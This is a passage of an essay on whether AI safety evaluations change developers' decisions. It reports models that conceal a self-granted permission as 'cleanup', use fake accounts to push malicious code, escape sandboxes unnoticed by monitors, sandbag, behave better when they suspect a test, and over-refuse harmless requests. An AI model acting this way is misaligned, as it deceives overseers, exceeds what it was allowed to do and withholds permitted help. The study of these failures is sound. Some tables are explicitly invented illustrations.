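A randomised trial could measure this directly, using harmless tasks that require similar skills. Everyone would have the internet and an AI model. One group would also get the published evaluation report, and another would get the report plus the test questions and elicitation methods. The results might look like this:

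| Materials | Participants who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Internet and model only | 20% |
| Plus the published report | 21% |
| Plus test questions and elicitation methods | 30% |

In this invented case, evaluators should publish their reports and restrict their methods. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting the ten-point difference would take about 290 people per group, and detecting the one-point difference would take more than 25,000. So a trial of realistic size could show that the methods are dangerous but could not prove that the reports are completely safe.

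Real attacks also provide evidence about hacking. Security companies could record when attackers first use a technique, and compare techniques that evaluators have published with similar ones kept private. If attackers adopt both equally fast, they probably learn little from publication that they wouldn't have found anyway. Evaluators could make the comparison fairer by randomly choosing which results to publish first, provided that defenders had already received all of them.

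## Whether findings change what developers do or only reassure

Research on AI can do harm even if nobody acts on the findings, but most of its benefits depend on someone acting. A finding that wrongly reassures people is worse than no finding, because they then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

In the release example, the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and release is worth 10 or −100. Suppose the developer believes its test is right 90% of the time, and so releases any model that passes. It is right about safe models, but dangerous models pass with some other probability, q. Releasing on a pass is then worth:

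0.72 × 10 − 0.2 × q × 100 = 7.2 − 20q

The table compares this with having no test.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Gain if the developer would otherwise have held back | Gain if it would otherwise have released |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as the developer believes | +5.2 | +17.2 |
| 36% | 0 | +12 |
| 60% | −4.8 | +7.2 |

A poor test still helps when a developer is careless, because it stops some dangerous models, but it does harm when it makes a cautious developer less careful. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only an expected gain calculated from the developer's own probabilities, which here are wrong. Even accurate good news can do harm if, as Binder argued, it leads self-interested developers to accept more risk.

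### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, mostly measure how capable a model is. The models they studied are now old, but anyone can repeat the method on new ones:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as school mathematics and medicine, and put all the tests on a common scale.
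2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum was each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and a figure near 0 means no relation.

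A higher score always means a safer model in these results:

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
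| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked general ability. They counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

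Safety-washing is easy when scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability. A company can train a larger model, do no new safety work, and advertise the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Google DeepMind reported results from one part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety measure, although that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability and the test's makers had included it only for comparison.

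The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, also penalises inaccuracy:

Brier score = calibration error + average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score makes the more accurate model look much better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

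A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. And a property can be important even if its benchmark correlates highly with capability. People are presumably safer with a model that repeats fewer medical myths, but if larger models repeat fewer of them anyway, safety researchers can do more good by working on other problems.

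As models become more capable, they look less safe on WMDP, a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a developer can't use ordinary progress on it to look safe. But the correlation is so strong that you could guess most of the ranking from general ability. Such a test is most useful when it shows whether a model has reached a particular level of danger, which a ranking can't show.

### Different tests, different winners

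Later work suggests that no single benchmark score can represent safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine benchmarks that had passed Ren and colleagues' test and found that many were barely correlated with one another, though three jailbreak tests were closely correlated.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Three separate traits explained 77% of the differences between models: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about requests whose harm depends on context. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful. So a developer can raise a safety score by making a model reluctant to help with anything.

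In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three agent-safety tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. But when it had to judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless ones as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent.

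The judging test, R-Judge, is flawed because always answering "unsafe" earns 0.69 on its main measure, which is higher than the scores of five real models. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent strong trade-off between two of the tests in their first seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. Ren and colleagues' correlations, which are less extreme and come from 26 models, may not persist with more models either.

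### What a pass leaves out

A test can show that a model has an ability, but can rarely show that it lacks one. In April 2026, AISI had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

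A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Anyone who took the earlier failure to mean that industrial systems were safe would have been wrong within weeks.

A model might also hide an ability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but by the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

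### Models that suspect a test

Another weakness of testing how a model tends to behave is that the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure shows how often the model had the thought, but not whether the thought changed what it did. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring the second. An investigator with interpretability tools looked for cases in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, and a judge model scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema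 complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the safety results for the effect.

Goodfire published a study of the effect in May 2026, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, by Aranguri and Bloom. They looked for written reasoning in which open models said they might be under test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* gives the main figures: models did this in about 3% to 6% of runs, and in those runs they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The effect on the overall score is:

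inflation = share of runs with awareness × difference in refusals

The inflation is at most 0.06 × 18, or about one percentage point. If the same 18-point difference held for a model that suspected a test in 96% of runs, the inflation would be about 17 points, but nobody has shown that it does.

Part of the difference may also arise because requests that look like tests are ones that models would refuse anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on cause and effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness itself raised refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff compared answers with and without thoughts about being tested, some of which they had inserted, and found little effect in open models. Counting voiced suspicions may also miss part of the problem, since in another experiment models trained on documents describing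 how evaluations work scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

Awareness seems to grow during ordinary training. The Olmo study compared two versions of an open model that differ only by about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning, and the later version's outputs expressed suspicion nearly twice as often.

This uncertainty already affects how people read results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test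 explains this. If awareness explains it, the improvement could disappear in real use.

#### Ways to correct for awareness

Interpretability can help evaluators see how a model would behave in real use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add certain notes to its code mainly when it thought it was being evaluated. When they suppressed its internal pattern for test awareness, it wrote code as it would in real use. They had found the pattern before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing what the model would later learn to hide.

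Anthropic tried something similar on its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns in the model linked to fake or suspicious content, it voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more, as a speaker describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. But *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that a model may notice the steering itself, and researchers then can't tell whether that affected the result.

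Statistical methods can detect some cases of underperformance without access to a model's internals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be extremely cautious on only some questions. A method that flags unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of these models and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. A model that was equally cautious on every question would be harder to catch without earlier scores for comparison.

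Monitoring after release, the other safeguard against a mistaken pass, is also getting weaker. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

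### Decisions that findings changed

Despite these limits, developers have changed several decisions after testing their models:

| Finding | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Strengthened safeguards, then released it |
| Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits | Gave access only to selected organisations |
| Fable 5 had similar abilities | Released it with extra restrictions |
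| GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws | Held back the weights for two weeks |

Anthropic probably gave up the most in its two decisions. The company kept its best model from most customers for about two months, then released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for biology, hacking and the development of advanced AI. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that the filters sent about 5% of ordinary requests to a weaker model. A company interested only in looking responsible would have had little reason to annoy so many customers. But the filter on AI development also stops rivals from using the model to catch up, so concern about safety doesn't fully explain the decisions.

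Outside testers also influence safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its findings with developers before release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In December 2025, a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested could still be broken. AISI's work probably contributed to the improvement, though companies also had their own reasons to make it.

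The evidence that interpretability has led to fixes is weaker. An early version of Mythos Preview added code to a file to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that patterns for concealment and manipulation were active inside the model, and that a tool for translating activations into words rendered the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The final version seemed to behave better. Interpretability clearly helped Anthropic understand what the early version was doing, but the improvement might have come from further training the company had already planned.

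Some findings have changed less than critics wanted. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous research acceleration. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi thinks Anthropic could not say that with confidence after METR's report. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

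thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher of its biology thresholds, but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work done with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Unless a developer names the decisive number in advance, it can always find that the latest increase was too small.

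### Decisions made on other grounds

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's stated reasons were to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. The delay was not a response to a test, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He also said it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

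The delay is a precaution that sacrifices a lot of competitive ground, since Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier findings may have influenced his general view of the risks, but no particular result is known to have caused the delay. It therefore doesn't show that a bad result can stop a training run.

Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This is closer to a decision based on findings, because the company has to measure how well it detects misuse to know when to resume. The example would be much stronger if Anthropic published the level of detection it requires.

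Another new rule makes Anthropic wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop future ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A waiting period gives people time to study a model, but it affects what happens afterwards only if someone can extend it when the results are bad.

Accidents have also forced changes, in response to real or attempted damage rather than evaluation scores. The Indian Express reports that after the break-ins of July 2026, OpenAI took one of the models involved offline and Anthropic paused the affected tests. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

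Companies may also adopt safety practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies then become more interested in it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, usually likes the effects but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. A practice that spreads this way may be useful, but its spread is little evidence of whether anyone acts on test results.

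### What the law requires

The EU AI Act imposes the most direct duty to evaluate. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce major risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal.

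California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still chooses the thresholds, and the maximum fine is far smaller than the revenue from a leading model.

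New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose their safety protocols, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Research Exposes Critical Flaws in Current Evaluation Methods*. Britain's AISI is one of the strongest government testing teams, but it can't approve or ban a model.

Disclosure helps outsiders notice when a company ignores a bad result. It can also encourage safety-washing, because a company that must publish results has reason to choose tests its models will pass. Only a duty to act on results, or a regulator able to stop a release, gives outsiders much protection from a developer determined to release a model anyway.

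### A record that would show results bind developers

Press releases can't show whether results bind developers, because companies seldom publish what they would have done without them. A useful record would begin before each test. The developer would write down its planned release date, the safeguards it intended to use and the result that would change either, and give the document to an outside evaluator. Afterwards the evaluator would record the result, the actual decision and any change to the threshold. Across many tests, the record might look like this invented one:

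| Result | Tests | Plans that became more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the threshold | 10 | 7 |
| Stayed below it | 30 | 3 |

The developer became more cautious 70% of the time after a bad result and 10% of the time after a good one. The difference of 60 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the results influence its plans. If both figures were 70%, something other than the results would be changing those plans. If the developer raised a threshold after seeing a result, the evaluator should count that as a failure to act on the result.

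A developer could cheat by writing down a reckless plan so that its real plan looks like a concession. Evaluators could check the written plan against budgets, contracts and staff schedules, which only insiders normally see. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 could do this. According to The Indian Express, their job would include verifying that companies keep their commitments and examining how those companies train their models.

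The record should also cover the models that passed. If evaluators checked a year later how many of them turned out to have an ability the test missed, they could estimate q, the chance that a dangerous model passes.
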